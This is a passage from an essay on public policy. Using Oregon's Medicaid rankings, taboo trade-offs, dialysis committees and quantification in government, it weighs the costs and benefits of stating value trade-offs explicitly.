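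The riverside city could face the same problem. Suppose it scores flood plans by the damage they avoid, and an official who spends ten years improving that score comes to see the score as the purpose of flood defence. Residents who want their street to stay a community will find that she is sincere and well informed but doesn't understand their complaint.

Defenders can reply that informal institutions also use crude substitutes for values, such as prestige or the mayor's preferences. They can also suggest changing the metrics from time to time or publishing them without a total. The college rankings offer some evidence for leaving out the total, but the council would then be protecting residents' judgement by withholding the number most of them would have used.

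### Trade-offs that people refuse to make

In 1987 Oregon stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The decision drew little attention until Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, died while his family was raising money for a bone marrow transplant. John Kitzhaber, a doctor who led the state senate, argued that Oregon already rationed care by leaving many people uninsured and should do so openly. Under his plan, a commission would rank treatments by priority. The state would insure more people but pay only for treatments above a line set by its budget.

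The commission's first list, in 1990, ranked treatments mainly by cost-effectiveness. The physician David Hadorn reported in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991) that the list placed capping a tooth above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill the patient, and splints for a painful jaw joint above removing an inflamed appendix.

Imaginary figures show how a formula can produce such a list. Suppose a tooth cap costs $40 and improves a patient's quality of life by 0.1 for four years, a gain equal to 0.4 years of full health. An operation costs $4,950 and gives a dying patient 45 more healthy years. The costs per year gained are

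$$\frac{40}{0.4} = \$100 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{4{,}950}{45} = \$110$$

so the tooth cap ranks higher. The price of one operation would pay for about 124 caps, whose small benefits add up to 49.5 years. The arithmetic is correct. Most people still think that the state should save the dying patient first, and Hadorn traced the trouble to this "rule of rescue". Others blamed poor data on costs and benefits.

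The commission abandoned the list. It grouped treatments into broad categories, ranked the categories partly on views from public meetings, and then moved individual treatments up or down by hand where the result looked wrong. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1996) compared the final ranking with published estimates and found no sign that it followed cost-effectiveness. Oregon still had an explicit list, but its order now rested largely on the commissioners' judgement.

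Oregon also needed federal permission. In 1992 the federal government refused, arguing that the ranking drew on the public's opinions about quality of life and so might undervalue the lives of disabled people, which would violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. The state revised its method, and a new federal administration approved the plan in 1993.

Some of this opposition was a reaction to seeing a price on a life. Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied such reactions in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000). They call an exchange between something people hold sacred, such as a life, and something ordinary, such as money, a taboo trade-off. A choice between two sacred things is a tragic trade-off. In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator who could pay for a transplant to save a five-year-old boy. For some participants, the alternative was to spend the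 money on the hospital's other needs. For others, it was to save another child. The researchers also varied what the administrator chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

Participants thought better of the administrator for deliberating at length in the tragic case, but worse of him for doing so in the taboo case, even if he saved the boy in the end. They apparently believed that a decent person would not need to think about it. The administrator was imaginary, so people might react differently to a real budget. But a formal framework requires officials to consider the exchange carefully and record the rate, which is what these participants disapproved of.

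Real decision-makers have reason to fear this reaction. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi described deaths caused by car defects to people eligible for jury service. They tended to punish a company more if it had compared the cost of a repair with the value of the lives it would save. A company that used a higher value of life, and so gave safety more weight, could face a larger award. A company that expects such jurors has a reason not to do the calculation, or not to write it down.

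Defenders can answer that the taboo often depends on how someone describes the choice. The hospital's other needs include other patients. If the administrator names the people he could treat with the money, he faces a tragic trade-off, and the public may respect him for thinking hard about it. Oregon meant to spend some of the money it saved on transplants on care for people who had none. This reply works only where the money protects something of the same kind. If a government saves on transplants to cut taxes, an honest description will not make the choice look tragic.

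Oregon's later experience also supports the defenders. Lawrence Jacobs, Theodore Marmor and Jonathan Oberlander found in *The Oregon Health Plan and the Political Paradox of Rationing* (1999) that the state rationed very little. It insured more than 100,000 additional people, and because everyone could see what a cut would remove, politicians found cuts hard to make and looked for more money. Because the first ranking and the quality-of-life survey were public, the absurd ranking could embarrass the commission into correcting it, and disability advocates could contest the framework by rejecting the survey.

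### Agreements that depend on silence

Some agreements might not survive if people had to state their reasons for them. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people with opposed moral theories can often agree on a particular case if nobody insists on a general justification. For example, three people can support a law protecting an endangered bird, one because the bird may be useful to humans, another because God created it, and a third because animals have rights. Sunstein thinks leaving the reasons unstated helps people who lose an argument, because they lose only that decision and do not hear the state declare their deepest beliefs false. He thinks it also leaves room for a society's views to change.

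Suppose three of the riverside city's five councillors vote for the storm barrier, one to protect property, one to save an old neighbourhood and one because she believes the city owes every district equal safety. If the council had to adopt one official reason, none of these reasons would get more than one vote.

This objection is weaker against a stated number than against a stated justification. The economists and philosophers who could accept a discount rate of 2% had different reasons, and a government could publish the rate without choosing among them. A framework can itself be an incompletely theorised agreement. But weights apply to more than one case. A councillor who votes for a formula that values a life at €6.7 million, rather than just for the barrier, may also be settling what the city will do about road crossings and fire engines, and she may have good reason not to decide that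 yet.

Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt's *Tragic Choices* (1978) makes a darker case for leaving a rule unstated. When there is too little of a lifesaving good for everyone who needs it, any open rule for sharing it conflicts with the belief that every life is beyond price. Calabresi and Bobbitt describe how societies protect that belief indirectly, for example by leaving the decision to doctors, who call it a medical matter, or to a body like a jury, which gives no reasons. Each method has drawbacks that eventually become hard to ignore, and the society then moves to another.

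Kidney dialysis is a famous example. In the early 1960s a Seattle hospital had far fewer machines than patients, so an anonymous committee of citizens chose who would be treated. Its members considered factors such as a patient's job, dependants and standing in the community. A magazine article in 1962 made the committee notorious. In 1972 Congress extended public insurance to nearly everyone with kidney failure, which ended the need to choose among patients but left the country with no stated limit on what it would pay.

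Defenders of silence should consider whom it harms. The patients whom the committee rejected died without being able to challenge its standards, because nobody had published them. The public, meanwhile, kept believing that every life was beyond price. If the riverside city quietly accepts a weaker dike in one district, everyone else can go on believing that the city protects all its residents equally. The people in that district share this belief, so they buy houses, skip insurance and decline to move.

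But explicitness also has drawbacks, and they do not always fall on the powerful. A disabled patient in Oregon could learn from an official method that her fellow citizens thought a life like hers was worth less. She could use that knowledge to challenge the method, but she might also have preferred that the state never compile it. Silence is easier to defend when it harms everyone equally, or when the people it harms would still choose it if they knew the facts. The city cannot claim that its silence about the weaker dike meets either condition.

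### Decisions that nobody seems to have made

A published number can hide the decision behind it. The historian Theodore Porter writes in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that "quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". He argues that officials rely on strict numerical rules mainly when outsiders distrust them. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, developed elaborate cost-benefit analysis under pressure from Congress, rival agencies and opponents of its dams. French state engineers had more prestige and could more often rely on their own judgement.

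On this account, a formula protects the person who uses it. A council that chooses plan A can tell the exposed districts that the model chose it. That would mislead them even if the weights were on the council's website, because councillors chose the weights. Publication also does not guarantee that anyone understands the trade-off. UNDP published its formula, but readers did not learn that it valued a year of a Zimbabwean's life at about 51 cents until Ravallion did the calculation.

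The remedy is to record who chose each setting and why. When ministers took over NICE's threshold, they at least made it clear whom voters should blame. A council could do the same by voting on each weight separately and recording who supported it. Porter's history suggests that officials will resist this, because part of the appeal of the numbers was that they helped officials avoid blame.

### What better institutions could fix

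One way to separate these problems is to imagine that everyone affected by a framework had full power to inspect, challenge and change it. Problems that would then disappear come from weak institutions, while any that would remain count against making commitments explicit.

A company could not withdraw a safety pledge by itself if the people the pledge protects had to agree. Independent auditors with full access could find harm that good paperwork now conceals, and council members could not blame a model for weights they had signed. These reforms all need explicit commitments. An auditor, for example, needs something to compare conduct with. In these cases, defenders of explicit commitments need only admit that being explicit is not enough.

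Value capture would remain even if residents had full control over a score. They could still come to care about the score more than the things it was meant to measure, and they would then use their power to defend it. Deliberation and a choice of several metrics might slow this down, but people who vote on a number every year always run some risk of becoming attached to it.

Some people would still refuse to put a price on a life. Better explanations can show people that the money could treat other patients, but they won't satisfy someone who understands this and thinks any such price is wrong. Publishing the price would also insult her, even after a fair vote. She may still prefer to know the price if the council is going to use one anyway.

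Some silent agreements would also break if they were made explicit, however fair the institutions are. This is the strongest argument against explicitness, but it only supports leaving people's reasons unstated and sometimes deciding one case without setting a weight for the next. A council can therefore refuse to assign a general value to an old neighbourhood, but it still has to tell people in the weaker district how likely they are to flood.
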